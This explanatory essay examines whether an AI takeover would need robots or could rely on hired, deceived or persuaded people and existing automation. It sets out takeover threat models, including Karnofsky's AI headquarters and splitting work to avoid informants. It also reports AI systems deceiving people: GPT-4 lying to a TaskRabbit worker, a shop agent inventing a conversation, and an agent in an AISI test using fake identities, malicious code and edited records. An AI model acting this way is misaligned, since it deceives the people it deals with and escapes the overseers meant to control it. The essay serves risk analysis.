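# Whether an AI takeover would need robots, or could use human labour and existing automation

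## What a takeover would need from the physical world

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not anyone dies. The concern centres on misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would oppose. Because AI systems are software, they cannot do physical work by themselves. Some writers conclude that an AI system would need a large robot workforce, supported by automated mines and factories, before it could act against humanity. Others think it could pay, persuade or deceive people into doing the physical work, or hack existing machines.

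### What software runs on

An AI model can run only on computer chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building. Parts fail regularly in a big data centre and technicians replace them, while crews repair the power lines after storms. The chips also depend on a long supply chain. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) lists high-purity quartz from specialised mines, the wafers that manufacturers make from it, the lithography machines that etch wafers into chips, and the construction of new buildings and power sources. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems running today, and said she would like somebody to map the whole production chain and count.

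Software depends on people for its upkeep and for many of its physical effects. It acts on the physical world through actuators, which are devices that turn signals into physical action, such as motors, valves and robot arms. Software already controls many actuators in power grids, factories, vehicles, drones and remote-controlled laboratories. Such machines are usually called existing automation in this debate. The computers that run physical equipment in power stations, factories and water works are called industrial control systems. Where there is no actuator, people do the work, including most repair and construction and a lot of carrying. Much of this work relies on tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down.

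An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. In principle, it can act on the physical world by sending commands to machines or by getting people to act for it, who may or may not know that the request comes from an AI. General-purpose robots, which can do many different physical jobs and often have a roughly human shape, would offer another way, either under their own control or by teleoperation (remote control).

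People also apply most of the force that rulers depend on. Software guides missiles and steers drones, but crews load and service them, and officers usually give the order to fire. Arrests, evictions and guarding buildings are almost entirely human work. Any of these people can refuse, hesitate or tell somebody. No country has an entirely automated military today. Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage when every country relies on one, and writes that a takeover would then be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted it.

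The danger of a takeover depends on an AI's access to physical means as well as its ability. The takeover threshold is the minimum combination of the two with which a takeover would succeed, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. A moderately capable system that already controls an automated army may be over the threshold, while a far more capable one on an isolated computer may be well short of it.

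### Seizing control, holding it, and surviving alone

Asking whether an AI "needs robots" combines at least three questions: what it needs to seize control, to hold control afterwards, and to survive if no humans are left. The answers can differ a good deal.

Suppose an AI agent blackmails the leaders of the world's strongest governments into following its instructions. It has seized control using only messages, without robots. Keeping control requires much more, because soldiers, tax officials and electricians must keep obeying those leaders, and a strike, a coup or one minister's confession could undo the arrangement. If a plague killed everyone a week later, the AI would have no opponents left, but it would run only until the first serious grid fault, because nobody would be there to repair it.

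A takeover could therefore lead to human extinction, but the two are different events. Cotra argues that before AI systems killed the last person, they would need machines that could keep them running and make more of them, or they would stop running too. She also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

Much scepticism conflates these questions. A sceptic on the website of the science magazine Discover argued that an AI which launched every nuclear weapon would destroy the infrastructure that powers it, and that any real AI of this kind ought to value its own preservation. This has some force as an argument about extinction, though it fails if the system miscalculates or is indifferent to its own survival. It gives no reason to think that the blackmailer in the example above would hold back. Conversely,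 a small colony of AI-run machines at a remote site might survive without people and still have no hope of defeating an army.

### Karnofsky's route from copies to a headquarters

The best-known attempt to show how software could win a physical contest is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky set aside why AI systems might attack and assumed that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is harsher than takeover as defined above because a takeover could be quieter.

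Earlier writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had assumed an AI vastly cleverer than people, able to invent new weapons and manipulate almost anyone. Karnofsky thought AI could be dangerous even without that assumption. He imagined an AI with no body that can do roughly what a capable person can do working remotely from a computer.

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained one owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapted estimates from an earlier report by Cotra and supposed that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The same hardware could then provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and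 reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The copies then earn money by doing the work of well-paid engineers, scientists and traders, and they or their owners spend it on more hardware. Some copies research ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thought their population could reach billions, with their own economy at least as large as the human one.

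All of this depends on servers that people own and could switch off, as he acknowledged. So the AI systems recruit human allies through deception, threats, or honest promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. This looks to the authorities like ordinary business, perhaps a trading firm with a large computing bill.

The property becomes what he called an "AI headquarters", where AI systems can safely run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and other military equipment. He allowed for other ways to get one. The copies inside an AI company might exploit holes in its security and fake their activity reports to turn the company's own server farm into the headquarters. AI systems might also strike a deal with a government or, where they already operate drones and weapons, defend a piece of land. Once the site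 is strong enough, outsiders hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now, and its purpose may stay ambiguous for a long time. Meanwhile people elsewhere, some unknowingly, may be manufacturing robots with hidden back doors. When the AI systems at the headquarters go on the offensive, others around the world can act with them.

He added a variant for a cautious world that runs only a few human-level systems. In that world, a single AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could recruit a few allies and begin the same process, with little competition for computing power.

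In this account robots come late, when people build them, or build the factories that build them, for AI systems that began with only network access. Some of the endings Karnofsky imagined, such as AI disabling everyone else's computers or releasing a biological weapon, might need few robots or none. He answered the objection that AI has no body by arguing that we should worry about it as we would about a vast and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The analogy shows how much thinking such a population could do, but is less helpful in explaining how it would use that thinking to obtain ports, steel and soldiers.

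The scenario's weakest part is its picture of the world in 2036, which includes an AI company and copies of its AI but very little politics. At 2021 prices, when a dollar bought around 10^17 calculations, the assumed training run would have cost ten trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's annual output. If prices halve every two and a half to four years, it would still cost between 150 and 750 billion dollars in 2036. Governments would be very unlikely to leave a project of that size alone. Rival powers might see another country's monopoly on such a system as close to a threat to their survival, and they would try to copy, steal or sabotage it, perhaps within months. The first owner might then put its copies to work on weapons and territory well before trading strategies.

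Managing the copies would also be a problem, since a firm that received a million new employees overnight would not know what to do with most of them. A new drug or machine also earns little until somebody has built prototypes, run trials and won approval. Turning AI copies into money could therefore be a good deal slower than Karnofsky supposed.

These objections weaken Karnofsky's timetable and headcount more than his conclusion, which does not need 300 million copies. A headquarters may even be easier to get, because states in a race of this kind would have reason to build isolated, hardened computing sites with their own power supplies, and to staff them with loyal people who talk to few outsiders. An AI system at such a site would have most of a headquarters without recruiting anyone. Karnofsky's conclusion depends more on AI systems coordinating. He argued that a "balance of power"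 between many companies' AI systems would not help if the systems were willing to side with each other against people. If they were not willing, much of his case would fail.

### Lee's objection

Timothy B. Lee made the opposite case in an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, explaining why he was not worried about AI taking over the world. He accepted that intelligence helps a would-be conqueror, but argued that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, none of which a rogue AI would have at the start. When he wrote, few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, so an AI that attacked humanity would be attacking the workers it needed to keep running.

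In the discussion below his essay on Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee questioned the step in Karnofsky's argument where AI systems develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He asked how they would do this, even with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, he argued, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. It also needs skilled workers, who will work out what they are making, and some of them will report it. A remote Pacific island has no neighbours to raise the alarm, but it also has no port or airport, so construction might take years before the first factory opens, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed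 for a global war. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not, but he still expected anyone other than a state who tried to build a first-rate military to be stopped long before it became a global threat.

This is a persuasive objection to the scenario in which an AI headquarters secretly buys land and raises an army, and Karnofsky's essay does not adequately address the problems of permits and a suspicious workforce. The objection is weaker against other routes to a takeover, because a government that has made a deal with an AI system, or whose leaders the AI is threatening, can issue its own permits and already has an army. Lee's point about power lines is mostly about the AI's survival. It shows that an AI would need the people who repair the lines, but leaves open whether it could give them orders.

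Lee partly agreed with his opponents. He found it entirely plausible that humanity would be in trouble if it put AI in charge of everything and the AI then turned hostile. His answer was to keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure, though he conceded that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do so. He thought trying to prevent hostile AI from ever existing was misguided. One reader of the essay objected that automated systems already have this kind of power, since warehouse workers follow a computer's packing instructions and drivers follow a navigation service's directions. A sceptical reply in the same thread was that it is hard to see how one gets from traffic jams and consumer drones to ruling the world.

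### Who thinks robots are necessary

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think a takeover would not need robots. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They expect that an AI that wanted bodies could also take over robots by hacking or social engineering, and that the longer AI takes to become clever, the more robots there will be. They also suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. People already hire and deceive others remotely, but the claim about the laboratory relies on abilities that nobody has observed.

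Karnofsky's view is close to theirs, although he expected robots and military hardware to matter before the end. Cotra argues that control might not require robots, but that extinction would require something that does their work. She does not insist on human-shaped machines, and she and Lee discussed whether AI systems might skip them and use tiny, partly biological, self-copying devices made with the help of human laboratory workers.

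Lee thinks a takeover would need physical capacity and that this capacity is a long way off. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is not mainly about how intelligent AI will become. A later essay in his newsletter Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, breaks Yudkowsky's case into three steps: people are on course to build superhuman AI, these systems will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use it well. It treats dismissing the first step as too complacent.

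In the debate, Lee's median guess was that machines that could replace people altogether were fifty years away, while Cotra thought they would more likely than not arrive within ten. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is at least as doubtful as Lee about the hardware, and calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to take over people's manual jobs any time within decades.

Lee conceded to Cotra that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, by giving exact instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces. He thought this would take tens of millions of people, and he did not think they would put up with it.

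## Hiring people to do physical work

The most ordinary way for software to get physical work done is to pay someone to do it. Unlike the workers in Lee's earpiece scenario, a person who accepts a single errand has to tolerate very little and may never learn who wanted it done. An AI agent that hired people this way would need to obtain money, find willing strangers, give them clear instructions, check the result and pay them. Software can already do part of each step.

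A test in 2023 made this idea famous. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examine whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. When GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it wrote to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, who asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot. The model reasoned in writing that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the exchange, which people have since retold as the moment an AI hired a human. The model came up with the lie itself, but researchers carried out its actions because it could not browse the web, and one of them had pointed it towards TaskRabbit.

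### Getting the money

Odd jobs are cheap. The best price list comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that the median listing there offered $25 per worker. Three hundred jobs at that price would cost $7,500, or $8,850 with the 18% commission reported in Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*. But a standing workforce of a thousand people, each paid $50,000 a year, would cost $50 million a year, not including tools.

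An agent could earn such sums, receive them as gifts or steal them. Agents have had mixed results earning money in public trials, such as the shops described below. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media, though its human creator looked after the money. Theft may be the quickest method. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that AI agents in a simulation had found ways to take $4.6 million from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Real thieves had robbed the same contracts, but only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the methods from news reports.

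Keeping the money is fairly easy, since any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing a passport. Spending it on rent, wages or a van is harder, because banks, landlords and tax offices want a named person or company. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person that can hire. Clubic reported that RentAHuman's terms deal with this by making the client behind the agent responsible for what the agent does and for paying the workers. A rogue agent would start without a willing client, so it would need to deceive one, recruit one or use a stolen identity, and in each case somebody might notice.

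### Finding willing strangers

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built RentAHuman in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An AI agent can search these profiles, post a job, choose among the applicants and handle payment without a person clicking through the site. It connects through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside services.

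People signed up quickly. The site claimed 73,000 workers two days after launch, though Wilkins could see only 83 profiles at the time (*New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*). It claimed 539,000 within about two weeks, and RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. However, profiles are free to create, and many people were probably just curious. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) cited the technology site Gizmodo's finding that only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet then needed to get paid.

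Even so, jobs rarely lacked applicants. The median listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample drew 29. It was less certain that any of them would finish the job. Wilkins described a $40 job to collect a parcel from a San Francisco post office. It drew 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. Finding people with rarer skills is harder still. The Debrief, citing a report in *Nature*, described a small group of scientists who offered specialised work on the site and an AI engineer who found a few legitimate listings among a lot of spam.

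RentAHuman also has no serious competitor among similar sites. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) searched two of them in May 2026 and found a single listing on one and none on the other. An agent that needed many people would do better to advertise on ordinary job sites, where most workers already look.

### Instructions, proof and payment

Language models write clear instructions, which are often all a person needs to do a short job. Mehta and Deshkumar found an agent account called Clawdia asking for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account, named Claude, offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that noticed beer was running low at a convention it was helping to run and paid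 a person to deliver more.

Workers do not always ask for a reason, either. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an offer of €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no purpose, and somebody did it. This suggests that many people will do an unexplained task for a small payment, but the errand was harmless, so it tells us little about their willingness to do something that looks dangerous.

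Agents are worse at managing people who hesitate. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on the site at $5 an hour, but no agent approached him. He then applied for jobs, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

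Remote hiring becomes expensive when the work has to be checked. YeckehZaare found that clients on RentAHuman asked for written confirmation in 57.8% of listings, a photo in 37.1%, a video in 26.6% and proof of location in 10.7%. An AI model can judge from a photo whether a sign is standing on the right corner, but not whether the sign stayed up after the worker left or whether a weld will hold. A worker can also fake the photo with an image generator. An agent could pay a second person to inspect the work, but this costs more and adds another witness.

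One group of listings involved no people on the client's side. An account called GroundAssist paid workers to phone organisations, including a public library, and send the answers to a web address where a program could collect them. In some of these listings, the address worked only on the computer that had posted the job, so a worker's answer would not have reached it.

Paying workers is mostly a solved problem. At launch the site paid them in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. It now offers escrow, where a third party holds the client's money until the client approves the proof, and workers can withdraw their earnings through the payment company Stripe. Some clients still do not pay. One of the study's researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and submitted a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application.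 Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, an AI researcher who took several jobs, told El País that some clients never paid him and others paid only after he insisted, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. His balance was three dollars. An AI that wanted to rehire the same people would have to pay them more reliably.

### How much of this is really AI hiring people

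Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings that RentAHuman showed publicly on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through programmatic channels, 47 by MCP and 52 by API, and the rest through the ordinary website. Bots can also operate a website, so the true share of automated listings may be higher. But a person can write a job and post it by API, so people, rather than AIs, may have decided to offer some of the 99. The timing of many listings suggests automation. The busiest MCP account, for example, posted 20 listings under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them.

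There were also 12 listings for reconnaissance or verification, eight for credential and account fraud, including the mass creation of email accounts, and four for impersonating somebody at work, one of them in job interviews at $60 an hour. Many of these listings were posted through the website, presumably by people. Seven simple rules for screening the text would have flagged 52 listings, all but one correctly by the study's count, yet the site appeared to have no moderation.

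Clients had filled 295 of the 12,049 worker places offered across the 303 listings, or about 2.4%, though the study reports this figure inconsistently. At one point it gives 295 as the number of listings wholly or partly filled, which is impossible by its own count because 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 must be worker places, since one listing can offer hundreds of them and the study attributes 194 of the fills to just nine listings, mostly for social-media engagement, and 42 to jobs for a single person. A table elsewhere in the study gives an overall rate of 0.8%, which does not fit the 295 either.

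Whichever figure is right, very little hiring took place. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled positions. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients took the work for free while people were still applying. The Instagram case is one confirmed example, but some clients may just have changed their minds. Meanwhile, the homepage displayed 12,049 "total bounties", and Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads is probably an earlier reading of the same counter.

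The market looked a little more physical by 31 May than in February, but the two studies of it measured different things. YeckehZaare examined 779 listings as of 31 May and found that 378 (48.5%) required some action in the physical world. Two people read each listing independently, and a third settled disagreements. The February study counted listings that required a worker on site, and found 14 of 303, or 4.6% (it gives 8.3%, which does not match its own count). Photographing any shop front, for example, is a physical action, but a worker in any city can do it. Of the 779 listings, 404 had already been cancelled.

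Only 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, while 676 were labelled human and 31 "other". Nobody can check these labels. In February, 300 of 303 listings had the human label, including all 99 from programmatic channels, so the labels were useless for identifying agents then and may still undercount them. The 72 agent-labelled listings also came from only 20 displayed names, so they are weak evidence of what agents want. A larger share of them were requests for physical action (75.0%, against 44.7% of the human-labelled ones), but 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, and YeckehZaare treats the gap as something to test on new data.

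Liteplo described the listings in a way that is consistent with the labels. He told Pérez Colomé in October 2026 that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents". The same article opens with a worker in Budapest who held up a sign saying that an AI had hired them, for $70 and two hours' work. The client was an artist, Peter Weiler, who was trying out the site. Four people who offered their services on the site told El País that no AI had ever hired them.

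The means for an AI to hire strangers exist, and they have worked at least occasionally, for jobs involving parcels, photographs and beer. Nobody has shown agents hiring people at any significant scale on their own initiative. The low fill rate is more a sign of low demand than of inability, since few people with money have yet had a reason to let an agent spend it on errands. One agent-run account did post a $90 job for a designer to draw up a shell for a robot companion, explaining that it needed a body.

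### Shops with an AI in charge

Running a shop is harder than arranging a single errand, because the manager has to keep people working towards a goal for weeks. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The model chose products, found suppliers, set prices and asked Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves at an hourly rate. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee objected. Later it promised to make deliveries in person.

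In a second phase, newer models and better tools improved the business considerably, and weeks of losses became rare. The agent's judgement about staff remained odd. It offered a person who had reported shoplifting a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In 2026 Andon Labs went further and gave an agent called Luna a shop on a San Francisco street, where it advertised jobs online, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. Andon Labs formally employed them, because the legal problem described earlier meant that a company had to sign for them.

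These trials show that an agent can carry out most of the steps of hiring and that its mistakes are rarely technical. It misreads people, forgets what it has agreed to and gives way to anyone persistent. A model with better judgement would avoid many of these mistakes without any change in robotics. The shops also had friendly landlords and a human company on call for emergencies, which a rogue agent would not have.

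### Strangers recruited for sabotage and fraud

Governments have already tried hiring strangers remotely for risky work. Since 2022 Russian intelligence services and their intermediaries have recruited people across Europe through the messaging app Telegram, often starting them on small paid jobs such as putting up posters and then offering more for filming, arson or worse. In December 2023 a court in Lublin, Poland, convicted 14 citizens of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine who had worked for a network that watched railway lines carrying aid to Ukraine and prepared to derail trains. In March 2024 Dylan Earl, a young Englishman taking instructions from the Wagner group over Telegram, organised the burning of a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He received 17 years in prison, and his accomplices received shorter terms. In May 2024 a teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. Lithuanian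 prosecutors said his handlers had promised him €10,000 and an old BMW, and a court sentenced him to three years and four months.

These recruits were cheap but not very good. Many left evidence on their phones, and the police caught them within weeks or months. Their handlers mostly stayed safe in Russia and hired replacements. The police could not arrest an AI either, but it would have no friendly state to protect it. Investigators who traced the payments or messages back to a server could have that server shut down.

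North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. The companies post their laptops to an American host, who keeps them switched on at home and installs software so that the workers abroad can log in from what looks like a US address. Christina Chapman, of Arizona, became a host after a stranger approached her online in 2020. She ran a "laptop farm" for about three years, which served workers at 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. Federal agents found over 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

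Other hosts earned much less. Three Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had made about $3,500, $4,500 and $51,000. A few months earlier, the US Justice Department had announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, but nobody knows how many it missed. The share of sabotage recruits who get away with it is also unknown, because those who are never caught do not appear in court records.

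Of the two, the laptop scheme is closer to what an AI would need. The host does dull, apparently legal work for a monthly fee and deals with her client only through messages, so she couldn't tell a human fraudster abroad from an AI agent. The scheme also gave its organisers trusted access to hundreds of companies, which would be more useful to an AI than burning down a warehouse.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

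Every hired person is also a possible informant. Suppose an AI hires n people and each independently has a probability q of reporting something that exposes the plan. The probability that nobody does so is (1 − q)^n. If q is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the plan has about a 95% chance of being exposed. At the same q, the chance of exposure is already about 50% with 69 people. The table gives the probability that nobody reports for other values of q and n.

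| People hired | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

Lowering q by a factor of ten has about the same effect as hiring a tenth as many people. The obvious way to lower it is to split the job so that no single worker sees anything worth reporting. A person who collects a parcel, another who rents a storage unit and a third who photographs a gate have each done something ordinary, and the police would have little reason to act on a report from any of them. Mehta and Deshkumar make the same point about RentAHuman, where workers see only the task, and a request to confirm opening hours looks innocent whatever it is for.

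Splitting the work usually means hiring more people, but it can still raise the chance that everyone stays silent. If it doubled the workforce to 600 and cut q from 1% to 0.1%, that chance would rise from 5% to 55%. The gain depends on splitting every part of the work. Suppose that 290 of the 300 workers do innocent pieces with a q of 0.01% each, while ten see something alarming and have a q of 5%. There would be a 97% chance that all of the 290 stay silent, but only a 60% chance that all of the ten do. The chance that all 300 stay silent would be about 58%, with almost all the risk coming from the ten.

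The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they often do not. One news story about an AI hiring strangers to prepare an attack could make hundreds of people reconsider a job they did last month, raising q for all of them at once. Workers who know each other also talk. But a report may lead nowhere because the police receive many odd ones, so q should count only reports that somebody acts on. Investigators may also find the plan without an informant, through payments, cameras or the damage itself.

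Nobody has measured q for this kind of work. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, estimated a related quantity in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) from three real conspiracies that came to light, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme. His lowest estimate of the chance that a conspirator would expose the secret was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 300 people would have roughly a 99% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. The rate shouldn't be applied to strangers from a job site, because the people in his cases were mostly officials with careers to protect, whereas somebody who earned $25 has no reason for loyalty. But that person may well suspect nothing, so secrecy in the AI case depends more on workers' ignorance than on their discipline.

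Splitting a plan into separate jobs takes more people and also adds ways for the plan to fail, because each job can go wrong. If a plan needs 20 jobs and each has a 90% chance of success, all 20 succeed only 12% of the time. Hiring two people for every job, so that only one has to succeed, would raise this to about 82%, at twice the price and with twice as many potential informants. This assumes that the AI can tell which of the two did the work properly, which is the step where software is weakest. RentAHuman's record, with most places unfilled and even a $40 parcel left at the post office for days, suggests that 90% is optimistic for now.

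Some work can't be split into parts that hide its purpose. Anyone hired to start a fire knows that it is a fire, and Lee's secret factory has the same problem. Work that depends on tacit knowledge is also hard to disguise, because an expert who must adjust a process by feel has to understand what it is for. Suppliers of dangerous materials often ask who the buyer is. And when work is split into innocent-looking parts, someone still has to assemble them. An AI might leave that step to a machine, or to a person it has won over without relying on pay, but a stranger hired to do it would see the finished object.

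## Persuading, deceiving and blackmailing people

An AI could also get help without paying for it. People might help because they do not know that an AI is asking, because they want it to succeed, because it is threatening them, or because they hold power and expect to gain from a bargain with it. These helpers differ in the abilities the AI needs to recruit them and in how much they can physically do for it. A deceived warehouse clerk may release one shipment, whereas a head of state who has struck a deal could provide ports, factories and an army.

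### People who do not know an AI is asking

To deceive someone, an AI needs a believable identity, a request that fits it, and good answers to whatever the person asks next. The person may then do anything their job allows, such as release a shipment, open a door or issue a new password, but they usually help only once. Human fraudsters already gain a lot this way. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters faked the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

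The clearest case of an AI agent trying this by itself comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The report lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July.

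That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can propose a change and human maintainers decide whether to accept it. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer, who refused to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent other people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. A member of the public suspected this and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

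AISI ran the test under unusual conditions, with open internet access for the agents and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI cannot yet say how far this agent treated the maintainer as part of a fictional test. Still, nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It failed against people who routinely distrust strangers' code at work, and a clerk without that habit might have been an easier target. If the maintainer had agreed, the agent's code would have run on other people's computers, with physical effects only where those computers controlled physical equipment.

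In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of a language model that brought hundreds of people to a non-existent Halloween parade "without even trying". The crowd gathered in Dublin on 31 October 2024 after a website run from Pakistan listed the event. The site's owner apologised and called it a mistake, and it is unclear how much of the listing a language model wrote. The case shows that a false notice can draw a crowd when it offers people something they already want to do. It is weak evidence about AI, and it doesn't show whether the same people would have done anything harder than turn up. They went home when they learned the truth. The supplement also describes an interactive storytelling event that language models planned and invited people to. This is better evidence that AI can gather a group, although the guests came for the storytelling.

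### People who want to help

Someone who believes in the AI's goal is more useful to it than someone it has deceived, because a believer can know the purpose of the work and still carry on. A believer could rent a building, keep a server at home, sign contracts and lie to the police. They could also do the final assembly that would alarm a hired stranger. To recruit a believer, an AI must either change what a person wants or find someone who already wants something similar, and then keep them loyal throughout the plan.

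*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI changes minds, with 6,923 people recruited online. The team was based mainly at AISI and the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, each person rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with that group.

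| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

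The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This would help an AI that lies, but the AI would still have to get someone to read several long messages.

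In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An AI could talk to its supporters every day at little cost, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations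 make the effect last.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. A separate study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing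 rose mainly among those who already did.

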